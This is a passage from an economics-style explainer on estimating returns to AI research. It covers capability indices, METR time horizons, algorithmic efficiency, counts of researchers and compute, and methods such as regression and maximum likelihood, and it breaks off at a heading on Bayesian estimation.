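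Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Suppose two imaginary benchmarks have a slope of 4 and difficulties of 2.0 and 3.0. GPT-4 would score 17 percent on the easier benchmark and 0.4 percent on the harder one, and GPT-5 would score 93 and 20 percent. If the difficulties were unknown, we could still calculate the gap between them from GPT-5's scores. Its log-odds are 2.6 on the first benchmark and −1.4 on the second. Dividing by the slope puts its capability 0.65 units above the first difficulty and 0.35 below the second, so the difficulties are one unit apart. If a later model scores 50 percent on the harder benchmark, its capability is 3.0, which is 1.4 units above GPT-4's. This comparison works even if the later model never took the easier benchmark, on which it would score 98 percent.

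Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because these do little to connect one benchmark with another. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The equation doesn't include dates or computing power, so the steady rise comes from the scores. A fitted line with one bend rises by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after. Taken alone, this is weak evidence of acceleration, because the same procedure also detected acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none.

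In the idea production function, capability C should replace ln A, up to a constant factor. A steady rise in C therefore corresponds to exponential growth in A, but the growth rate depends on the arbitrary scale of C. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the public index is instead scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If A = e^C, A grows 1.7-fold a year on the first scale and several hundred thousand-fold a year on the second. The index can show when progress sped up or slowed down, but it cannot by itself give a value for r.

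The choice of benchmarks seems to matter less. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.95 between the Epoch index and a measure built from a different set of benchmarks, across 118 model versions. On a matched sample, the best models improved by 1.16 standard deviations a year on the Epoch index and 1.24 on the other.

A single number still hides specialization. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If a laboratory shifted its efforts from images to code, its models' overall scores could rise or fall depending on how many benchmarks of each kind the index contains. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two would double its weight. Nearly all models score close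 to zero on the newest benchmarks at first, so the difficulty of those benchmarks is uncertain and probably overestimated. The public index also takes each model's best score across settings such as how much it thinks before answering, so extra computation when a model is used can raise its measured capability.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, rather than inferring it from the scores of AI models. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For tasks without reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate as a function of task length. The model's time horizon is the task length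 at which this curve crosses 50 percent. The curve has the same form as the equation of Ho and colleagues, where D is the logarithm of the task's length and C is the logarithm of the horizon.

GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not how long the model can work, and that it does not mean the model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

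In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 130.8 days since 2023, which is nearly sevenfold growth a year. Since 2019, the doubling time was 196.5 days. METR had just enlarged its set of tasks, and with the old set the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days. The new tasks raised the measured growth rate by about a quarter and would raise an estimate of r based on the horizon by the same proportion. In March, METR corrected a statistical error that had affected its measurements, so the January figures are provisional.

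The time horizon is also reaching the limit of what its tasks can measure. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring the length of a long task requires people to spend days on it. Tadepalli counts 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, only five of which have lengths measured from human attempts. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier ones. This makes the horizon shorter on real work, but it distorts the horizon's growth only if the gap changes over time. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels.

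The horizon is measured in hours, so it makes sense to say that it has doubled, but an hour is not a natural unit of knowledge. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's horizons and found that one additional unit of capability, C, corresponds to a 40-fold longer horizon. Their trend of 0.55 units a year then implies that the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year, close to METR's own figure since 2023. The two measures agree well on the pace of progress, yet the logarithm of the horizon grows 3.69 times as fast as C. Using the horizon as A, rather than the exponential of C, would therefore give an r 3.69 times as large for the same models and research effort.

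### How much computation a fixed performance requires

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Its unit is more clearly connected to research, but estimates of its growth vary widely.

A 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which many later calculations use, put the gain at about threefold a year. Tadepalli reports that it covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived 3.5-fold from time horizons, and Ho and colleagues derived sixfold from their capability scale. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress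 in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) find that the gain depends on the amount of compute, so they dispute that there is a single rate. Cunningham and colleagues express their result as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Performance held fixed | Training covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | 3-fold | Accuracy in predicting text | Pretraining |
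| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | Time horizon | All stages |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | Capability on the common scale | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho's 2026 essay | 10-fold | Judgement from several measures | All stages |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.5-fold to 2.5-fold, depending on scale | Accuracy in predicting text | Pretraining |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, and only up to 2023. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The study therefore leaves out the later training that teaches models to reason through a problem before they answer, which Ho's guess of tenfold includes.

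The period makes a large difference even within one method. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T, and that it rises as a power γ of this product. Then

g_A = g_h/γ − g_T

where g_h is the growth rate of the horizon and g_T that of training compute. They estimated γ at 0.454 from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. If the horizon doubles every seven months and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, as it roughly did from 2019 to 2025, the formula gives about threefold; with their own data, they obtained 3.5-fold. Putting in METR's doubling time since 2023 and leaving the other numbers alone gives nearly 16-fold. Either methods have improved much faster in recent years or one of the other numbers has changed as well.

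The hardest step is dividing the credit between methods and compute, because the newest models usually have more of both. Ho and colleagues write capability as

C = k·ln T + q

where k is the payoff to compute and q the quality of the methods. They found k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, again comparing sizes within a generation, and averaged the results to 0.168. Among the best models, q rose by 0.297 a year. To gain as much from compute alone, a laboratory would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The three generations give values of k between 0.12 and 0.20, and annual gains between fourfold and 20-fold.

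Studies that don't compare models within a family have to make stronger assumptions. Ho acknowledges that the 2024 study assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. If laboratories with more compute also have better methods, the calculation attributes some of the improvement to the wrong cause. Ho cites Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

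Better data may account for much of what these studies attribute to algorithms. In Ho's example, DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the larger BERT with 3 percent of BERT's training compute. Its developers trained it on the larger model's outputs, a technique known as distillation. The usual accounting ignores the compute used to train the larger model, so it counts the benefit of that compute as an efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation, but many developers do not say how they produced their training data.

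### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with current methods, then removed individual improvements to see how much more compute the models needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold, but the improvements together saved only 7.9-fold because their effects partly overlap. A 7.9-fold saving is far too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023.

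The rest of the explanation is that the gains change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move to the Transformer and a better division of compute between model size and the amount of training data made up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

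This creates a problem for the growth model, because measured efficiency can rise without new ideas. In results Ho quotes from these experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as training compute rose 30-fold. Suppose this pattern continues and a laboratory adopts the Transformer once, discovers nothing more, and increases its training compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. Its efficiency would appear to grow 1.8-fold a year when measured against the LSTM, but would not grow when measured against the Transformer. Both calculations are correct and differ only in the reference method.

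The experiments also have serious limits. Ho notes that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute. He also notes that the work omits improvements from later stages of training and takes the effect of better data from other studies. The experiments show that scale can produce large apparent gains, but they do not show how much scale has contributed at the largest laboratories since 2023.

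### Which measure can stand for the knowledge stock

In the idea production function, A should rise only when researchers learn something new. The time horizon and the Epoch index also rise when a laboratory trains an existing design with more compute. Tadepalli, drawing on the work of Whitfill and colleagues, attributes 46 percent of the growth in the horizon to software, with a range of 31 to 71 percent, and the rest to compute. For the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, software's share is 52 percent. A study that used either measure as A and counted only researchers as effort would attribute all of the growth to them and roughly double the estimate of r.

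The Aggregate State of the Art Index has the same defect, and there is no comparable estimate of how much of its growth comes from computing power. But it covers many kinds of task and extends back to before large language models. It suits studies that include computing power as an input, provided they do not treat its growth rate as the growth rate of knowledge.

Algorithmic efficiency is the best candidate for A, because it excludes the effect of training compute and has a natural unit. But the estimate of r depends heavily on which efficiency figure is used. For the same growth in effort, an efficiency gain of tenfold a year gives an r 2.1 times as high as a threefold gain. Replacing Gundlach's small-scale rate with the rate at the scale of the largest models raises r by a factor of nearly 2.3. To avoid mistaking larger budgets for new ideas, researchers would have to compare old and new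 methods at equal compute, and do so at several levels of compute. Ho and colleagues come closest with q, the part of capability that compute does not explain. Its estimated growth ranges from 0.26 to 0.40 units a year across the three Llama generations, varying much less than the efficiency gains calculated from it, but its units depend on the arbitrary scale of the capability index.

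## Measuring research effort

Studies of machine learning have measured research effort by counting authors, papers, employees and dollars, which have grown at very different rates. These differences affect estimates of the returns to research effort, because along a steady path r = g_A/g_R. A count that misses half of all researchers every year still gives the right r, since the constant δ absorbs the error, but a count that misses a growing share of them makes r too high. For example, if the knowledge stock and true effort both rise 16-fold, r is 1, but if measured effort rises only fourfold, the estimate is ln 16/ln 4 = 2. A count that grows too fast makes the estimate too low.

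### Authors and papers

Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation measures research effort by counting the different people who published on a topic, using Web of Science (an index of journals and conference papers) and arXiv (a site where researchers post their papers). *What's New Under the Sun* reports that effort in computer vision rose about tenfold by this measure. The count gives a student who helped with one experiment the same weight as the person who ran the project, and it leaves out engineers whose employers don't publish.

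Counting papers instead gives more weight to people who publish a lot, who may also be doing more of the research. The two counts are linked:

authors = papers × (authors per paper)/(papers per author)

Paper counts and author counts diverge when teams get larger, and *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* describes the evidence for growing teams across science and invention as fairly strong. If the number of papers triples while the average team grows from three people to four and papers per author stay the same, the number of authors quadruples. The paper count then gives an r 26 percent higher than the author count does. Papers are also a product of research, and Douglas and Verstyuk use the yearly number of AI papers as a measure of output. If researchers published less per head because good results had become rarer, a paper count would show a fall in effort even if effort had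 not changed.

Both methods require deciding what counts as part of the field. Erdil and colleagues count authors in OpenAlex, an open database of publications that labels papers by topic. For computer vision, they include only papers labeled both "computer vision" and "deep learning" (the use of neural networks with many layers). By their figures, this group grew about 1.9-fold a year between 2012 and 2022, or nearly 600-fold in all, because hardly anyone belonged to it at the start. Dividing efficiency growth by this group's growth gives an r of 1.45. If they had counted everyone in computer vision, and that larger group had grown 25 percent a year, the same calculation would have given 4.1.

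Narrow counts of research effort usually grow faster than broad ones in a young field because they start from a lower base. This is why measured corn research grew 20-fold if the count covers only breeding and engineering, but 6-fold if it also includes work on pesticides and fertilizers. The broader count gives an r about 1.7 times as high.

Erdil and colleagues would prefer to choose the count of research effort with which the idea production function best fits the data. They report that this often fails because no available count fits significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect. Researchers then have to use judgement to decide where to draw the boundary of research effort, and a careful study should show its results for more than one boundary.

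### Employment and laboratory staff

Douglas and Verstyuk use a much broader measure, the number of computer systems analysts and computer scientists working in the United States, taken from census records from 1970 onwards. Most of these people have never worked on AI, but the measure is still valid if AI researchers are a constant proportion of them, as Douglas and Verstyuk assume. That assumption is hard to believe for recent years, because growth in the occupation slowed substantially after 2000 while machine learning went from a specialty to a large industry. The measure therefore probably misses much of the growth in effort.

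Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of staff growth at the leading AI laboratories, one for 2022 to 2024 and the other for 2023 to 2025. Both are between twofold and threefold a year. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* calculates from Epoch AI's data that staff grew 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic. Market research firms often give higher staff numbers than the press reports behind Epoch's data, and they do not publish their methods.

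The larger difficulty is that most people at an AI company may not be researchers. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* describes a plan to grow from about 4,500 to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, with the new staff spread over engineering, research, sales and product development. According to Epoch AI's study of job postings, sales and related work is now the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose a company doubles its staff from 1,000 to 2,000 while the proportion of researchers falls from 50 to 40 percent. The number of researchers then rises by only 60 percent, from 500 to 800. If efficiency tripled in the same year, r would be 1.6 when calculated from total staff and 2.3 when calculated from researchers alone.

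### Estimating the skill of a team

Headcounts ignore differences in ability, which may be large. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) tried to capture them by training a neural network on 49,251 machine learning publications. For each paper, the network's inputs include the number of publications, citations and h-index of up to 20 authors over four years. (A researcher with an h-index of 10 has ten papers with at least ten citations each.) The inputs also include the ranking of each author's institution, the institutions' grant funding over five years, the number of authors from universities, governments and companies, and the date of publication. If a paper has more than 20 authors, the network uses the first 15 and the last five, because senior researchers are often listed last.

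From this information, the network predicts how many citations the paper will receive in the following years and the rank of the journal or conference that will publish it. Everything the network learns about the authors passes through a single number in the middle of the network, and the final predictions are linear functions of this number and the publication date. Training therefore pushes the network toward the number that best summarizes the team, which Besiroglu and colleagues use as their measure of human capital.

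On 4,081 publications held out of training, the measure explained more than 55 percent of the variation in each outcome, roughly four to five times as much as common alternatives such as the h-index or earlier citations. Part of the advantage comes from using more information, but the network's prediction errors were also at least 40 percent lower than those of a linear method with the same inputs. The measure still worked for teams in which nobody had more than two earlier publications, where most alternatives were nearly useless. This matters in a young field, where junior researchers do much of the work.

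The measure predicts citations well, but citations differ from research effort. A paper from a famous laboratory may attract more citations for the same work, and the network's inputs include the ranking and funding of the authors' institutions. Rich institutions also have more computing power, so the score may include some of the effect of computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that their method also counts the benefit of a company's trade secrets as human capital.

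Like log-odds, the score lacks a natural unit, so a doubled score does not necessarily mean twice the skill. If the score equaled the square of true effort, estimates of λ and r from it would be half their true values. A headcount avoids this problem because it has a natural unit, one person.

### Adding people and computing power together

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Erdil and colleagues measure research effort on the chess program Stockfish solely by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform. That number grew 23 percent a year. Most studies have no such record and have to combine people and computers into one quantity, which they can do by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending.

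The reasoning assumes that a laboratory buys the cheapest combination of inputs for the research it wants to do. Suppose it spends $30 million on people and $60 million on computing power. If the last dollar spent on computing added more to research effort than the last dollar spent on people, the laboratory could get more effort for the same money by moving some of its spending from people to computing. At the cheapest combination, the last dollar spent on each therefore adds the same amount. One percent more people costs $0.3 million and one percent more computing costs $0.6 million, so the extra computing adds twice as much effort. If one percent more of both raises effort by one percent, the elasticity of effort is one third for people and two thirds for computing, equal to their shares of spending.

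In general, let L be the number of people, w their wage, E the quantity of experimental compute, p its price, and μ the cost of one more unit of effort. Minimizing the total cost wL + pE for a given amount of effort R requires

∂R/∂L = w/μ and ∂R/∂E = p/μ

Multiplying the first equation by L/R and the second by E/R turns the left-hand sides into elasticities:

ε_L = wL/(μR) and ε_E = pE/(μR)

If the elasticities sum to 1, μR equals total spending wL + pE. Each elasticity is then the input's share of spending, S_L or S_E, and

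g_R = S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E

Requiring the elasticities to sum to 1 is a minor restriction, because the exponent λ already allows for diminishing returns to total effort. The assumption that laboratories minimize costs is more doubtful. If a laboratory cannot buy as many chips as it wants, its last chip is worth more to it than the price, so the spending share understates the elasticity of computing power. The shares also change over time, in a direction that depends on how easily computing power can replace researchers.

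Cunningham and colleagues use this formula and an equivalent one, in which the growth of effort is the growth of research spending minus the growth of input prices. The price index has to cover both inputs. Suppose spending triples in a year, wages rise 10 percent and the price of computing power falls 30 percent. If one third of spending goes to people and the rest to computing, real effort rises about 3.7-fold. Dividing spending by wages alone, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips, gives a rise of only 2.7-fold. If efficiency tripled that year, r would be 0.84 by the first measure and 1.1 by the second. Both are valid descriptions, but they define effort differently. The second defines it as the number of researchers the money could hire, so the benefits of cheaper computing show up as higher research productivity.

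### How laboratories divide their spending

Estimates of the shares vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If computing power accounts for the other two thirds, staff doubles every year, and computing power grows 3.3-fold, the rate they cite for the total quantity of AI chips, then

g_R = (1/3)·0.69 + (2/3)·1.19 = 1.03

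which means that effort grows about 2.8-fold a year.

Douglas and Verstyuk give computing power a weight of only 20 percent. They base this on the American scientific research and development services industry, where employees' pay was about 80 percent of value added in 2017, and assign the rest to computing. But value added excludes what a company buys from other companies, including rented computing power, so this method probably gives people too much weight. Besiroglu and colleagues instead estimated the elasticities from published results in image recognition and inferred from them that a cost-minimizing laboratory would spend between 29 and 44 percent of its budget on computing power.

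The table shows how these choices affect r if algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Where computing power is an input, it grows 3.3-fold a year.

| Growth of staff per year | Weight of computing power | Growth of effort per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | None | 1.7-fold | 2.1 |
| 2-fold | None | 2-fold | 1.6 |
| 2-fold | 20 percent | 2.2-fold | 1.4 |
| 2-fold | 67 percent | 2.8-fold | 1.1 |
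| 3-fold | None | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3-fold | 67 percent | 3.2-fold | 0.9 |

If staff doubles every year, leaving out computing power raises r from 1.1 to 1.6. If staff triples every year, leaving it out makes almost no difference, because both inputs then grow at nearly the same rate and their weights hardly matter.

A constant weight cannot correct for an input series that is too broad. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI used a constant proportion of the country's computers, but they report evidence against this. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. If AI's share of computing also rose sixfold, their series understates the annual growth of AI computing power by about 15 percentage points. Correcting this would add only 3 points to the annual growth of research effort, because computing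 has a weight of 20 percent. If AI's share of computer scientists rose equally fast, correcting for that would add another 12 points, because people have a weight of 80 percent. Their employment data cannot show whether it did.

Most of the figures needed to set the weights for the leading laboratories are unpublished. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the computing power that laboratories use to run AI systems as research assistants. They also lacked figures for the number and pay of researchers, as distinct from other staff, and for total research spending over several years. The best data are on how laboratories divide their computing power. According to one estimate they cite, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on the final training of released models. Other estimates give similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo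 3, a family of openly documented models. Calculating experiments' share of total research spending would also require the wage bill.

Trial runs matter for studies that measure only the computation used to train the finished model. Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, counted each model's final training run but not the trials before it. If trials always take up the same share of total computation, say nine tenths, growth in the final run's computation is a good guide to growth in the total. If the share varies between projects, it adds noise, which tends to make the estimated elasticity of computing power too low.

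The split of research spending between people and computing has probably changed since 2024. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about fourfold a year. If computing made up two thirds of the research budget in 2023, spending on research computing grew at the same rate as this total, and the wage bill tripled each year, then people's share of the budget would have fallen from 33 percent to about 17 percent by 2026. The old weights would then give too little weight to computing, the faster-growing input, and the estimate of r would be slightly too high.

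### Research done elsewhere

Progress on a benchmark also depends on people outside the subfield. Besiroglu and colleagues note that methods that improved results on ImageNet have often also improved work on language, audio and games. For example, residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, became popular in image recognition and are now a standard part of language models. Researchers also developed the Transformer for translation and later applied it to images.

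Leaving out such contributions can bias r in either direction. Suppose a new subfield grows from 1,000 to 8,000 researchers while neighbouring fields grow from 20,000 to 40,000, and each neighbour contributes a tenth as much as an insider. Total effort then rises from the equivalent of 3,000 insiders to 12,000, which is fourfold instead of eightfold. If the knowledge stock also rises eightfold, r is 1.5, but counting only insiders gives 1. In an old subfield with fast-growing neighbours, counting only insiders makes r too high. Programs that solve satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle, may be an example. According to Erdil and colleagues' figures, the efficiency of these programs doubled every two years while the number of authors grew only about 9 percent a year, which gives an r above 4. An estimate that high may mean that research on these programs is unusually fruitful, or that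 much of the relevant effort took place outside the subfield.

University research raises the same problem for studies that count only laboratory staff. Suppose a laboratory's research staff grows from 1,000 to 2,500 in a year, while academics contribute the equivalent of 1,000 people at the start and 1,200 at the end. Combined effort then grows 1.85-fold instead of 2.5-fold, and if efficiency tripled, r is 1.8 instead of 1.2. The correction is likely to be smaller in practice because academics can seldom test their ideas on very large models, so many of their findings may not help the laboratories. Also, if these growth rates continued for three years, the laboratory would account for 90 percent of combined effort, and academics would have little influence on the growth of combined effort.

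Besiroglu and colleagues avoid drawing a boundary by comparing papers from the same year. They assume that every team can draw on the same published knowledge, wherever it came from, and ask whether teams with more skill or computing power made larger gains. This works as long as most methods are public. The comparison shows how a team's inputs affect its own results, but not how fast the whole field's effort has grown.

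### Other aims and changing quality

Much of the effort that these studies count is not aimed at any benchmark. A computer vision researcher may work on making models smaller or on applying a known method to medical scans. Counting such work distorts r only if its share of the total changes. If a field grows tenfold while the share of its members trying to improve general methods falls from a half to a quarter, the relevant effort grows only fivefold, and the true r is 1.4 times the estimate. What's New Under the Sun argues that in corn research the share would have had to fall implausibly far for research productivity to have stayed constant, and the same argument applies to computer chips. Mismeasured effort is a stronger objection in a field that grew only tenfold and found many new uses, although the share would still have had to fall by nine tenths for productivity to have stayed constant.

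The average quality of researchers may also change as a field grows. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2023), who argue that the next researcher to join may be less productive than the average one already there. If a field doubles its staff and the newcomers are 70 percent as productive, true effort rises 1.7-fold, and an r based on headcount is about a quarter too low. Douglas and Verstyuk defend their headcount by noting that computer scientists' wages have stayed above average wages by a steady margin since 1970, which suggests that their relative skill has not changed much. This is reasonable evidence for the occupation as a whole but weak evidence for the small part that works on AI.

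Whether to correct for falling researcher quality depends on the purpose of the estimate. If expansion always brings in less productive people, their lower productivity is one more reason for λ to be below 1, and an uncorrected headcount is the right measure for predicting the effect of further hiring. If the added researchers were as good as the existing ones, the same estimate would give too low a forecast.

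## Estimating the returns to research from records and researchers

Estimating λ and β is difficult even with good time series for the knowledge stock and research effort, because the idea production function describes smooth progress and benchmark records improve irregularly. Erdil and colleagues survey four methods: dividing one growth rate by another, linear regression, maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation. Which method to use depends mostly on how much data there is.

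An invented benchmark shows how the two simplest methods work. The table gives the number of authors and the year-end record for each of ten years. The odds serve as the knowledge stock A, so the log-odds are ln A and the yearly gain in log-odds is the stock's growth. The series follows the idea production function with λ = β = 0.5, so the true r is 1. Luck then raises or lowers each gain by up to about 11 percent.

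| Year | Authors | Record (percent) | Log-odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.9 | −2.00 | |
| 2 | 120 | 19.8 | −1.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 150 | 31.0 | −0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 180 | 41.6 | −0.34 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 220 | 50.2 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 440 | 61.5 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 880 | 73.7 | 1.03 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 80.5 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 1,100 | 85.2 | 1.75 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 89.0 | 2.09 | 0.34 |

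### Dividing the growth rates

The simplest estimate is r = g_A/g_R. Between year 1 and year 10, the log-odds rose by 4.09, or 0.454 a year. The number of authors rose 12-fold, a growth rate of ln(12)/9, or 0.276 a year. The estimate of r is therefore 1.65, well above the true value of 1.

The estimate is too high because the formula holds only on the steady path, and this field starts far below it. In year 2, the stock is so small relative to effort that it grows by 0.60 while the number of authors grows by 0.18. Much of the early progress is the stock catching up to the steady path, which would have happened without any growth in effort.

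The same thing can happen with real data. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues get an r of 2.4 by dividing growth rates and 0.83 from a fuller model. People use the ratio anyway because it needs only two numbers. Cunningham and colleagues recommend it for AI laboratories, where long data series are scarce. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also use it for laboratory data. They had only an average growth rate for software, so they had to assume constant progress.

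Three dates are enough for a better calculation. Since A^β rises in proportion to cumulative R^λ, any three dates 0, 1 and 2 satisfy

((A₂/A₀)^β − 1)/((A₁/A₀)^β − 1) = (sum of R^λ from 0 to 2)/(sum of R^λ from 0 to 1)

If we assume a value for λ, only β is unknown. Suppose we use the ends of years 1, 5 and 10 and set λ to 1. The author counts add up to 670 for years 2 to 5 and 5,290 for years 2 to 10, so the right-hand side is 7.9. The left-hand side equals 7.9 when β is 0.92, which gives an r of 1.08. Setting λ to 0.5 instead gives an r of 0.99. Both estimates are much closer to the true r than the ratio is, even though the first uses a λ twice the true value.

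Bloom and colleagues used another shortcut for the American economy, comparing research productivity at the beginning and end of the period. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the shortcut's error is only a few percent in that case, but they recommend never using it, because the three-date equation uses the same data without approximating.

### Regression

Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives

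ln(growth) = ln δ + λ·ln R − β·ln A

where A is the stock at the start of the interval. This is a straight-line relation, so ordinary linear regression can find the λ and β that leave the smallest squared errors. The invented series supplies nine observations. In the one for year 7, for example, growth is 0.56, R is 880 and ln A is 0.47.

The regression gives a λ of 0.55 and a β of 0.53, with standard errors (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.13 and 0.10. The ratio of λ to β is 1.03. Regression does better than dividing growth rates because it uses the order of events. From year 2 to year 5, the stock grew quickly, effort grew slowly and the gains shrank, which is evidence about β. In years 6 and 7, the number of authors doubled twice and the gains recovered, which is evidence about λ.

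The method needs short intervals because the equation treats effort as constant within each one. The stock must also rise in every interval, because the logarithm of zero growth is undefined.

### Why steady growth hides the exponents

The standard error of r in the regression is 0.08, smaller than that of either exponent, λ or β. Errors in the two exponents tend to have the same sign, so they partly cancel in the ratio.

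In the extreme case, the effects of rising effort and a rising stock cancel completely. Suppose the stock grows 30 percent a year and effort 20 percent, both continuously compounded. Growth stays at 30 percent as long as 20λ = 30β, so (λ, β) could be (0.3, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4) or (0.9, 0.6). With a suitable δ, each pair fits the data perfectly, and a hundred more years of the same growth would not help to choose between them. Only the ratio r = λ/β, which is 1.5 in every case, can be estimated.

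The pairs give different forecasts once growth stops being steady. If effort doubled overnight, growth would jump to 37 percent with the first pair, 45 percent with the second and 56 percent with the third. If effort stopped growing, growth would slow to 26, 23 and 20 percent respectively by the time the stock doubled.

Real series are rarely perfectly exponential, but many come close. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that n observations count as only n(1−ρ²) for estimating λ and β separately, where ρ is the correlation between ln A and ln R. In Bloom and colleagues' data on American productivity, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data count as about three. In the invented series it is 0.96, and the regression succeeds only because luck has so little effect. If luck were three times as large, the standard error of λ would be about 0.4, and the estimate would be of little use.

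Sudden changes in research effort can help estimate λ and β separately. When effort suddenly doubles, growth rises by a factor of 2^λ and then fades at a pace that depends on β. A company closing a research team or a funding agency cutting a programme would provide similar evidence. But duplication is probably worse in a sudden surge, so the estimated λ may be too low for long-run forecasts.

Differences between subfields can also help estimate λ. If two subfields have the same stock, and one has four times as many authors and grows 1.5 times as fast, then λ is ln(1.5)/ln(4), or 0.29. This requires δ to be the same in both, which is hard to check when benchmarks have no natural unit.

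### Maximum likelihood

The third method starts from an explicit model of luck. One version that Erdil and colleagues use is

dA/A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)·dt + σ·R^(λ/2)·A^(−β/2)·dW

The first term is the usual idea production function. In the second, dW is a random step with an average of zero, and σ sets the size of the fluctuations. Because the random steps can be negative, the stock may stay flat or even fall. Extra effort works like extra time, so quadrupling R^λ for a year quadruples expected progress but only doubles the typical fluctuation, just as four years of research would. For any values of δ, λ, β and σ, the equation gives a probability for the observed series, and maximum likelihood estimation finds the values that make this probability highest.

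American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so the regression cannot be used. Using maximum likelihood, Erdil and colleagues estimate a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.4, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. As expected from the correlation, each estimate is nearly useless on its own. If λ is positive, r is about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. But when they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six, and a standard test could not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13). They conclude that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of effort influenced productivity at all. Anyone who believes for other reasons that it did can still use the estimate of r.

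Stockfish is a better case because it has 255 observations and an effort series that did not rise in step with the program's efficiency. The estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, with standard errors below 0.1, and the test rejects a λ of zero (p = 0.004).

The weakness of maximum likelihood is that it requires choosing a model of luck. Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, and such a jump is almost impossible under a model with ordinary random steps. For this case, Erdil and colleagues switched to a family of distributions that allows occasional large upward jumps. A subtler choice is whether researchers working at the same time share the same luck or each have their own. Erdil and colleagues report that this choice substantially affects λ, β and r, and theory gives little guidance on it.

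### Bayesian estimation

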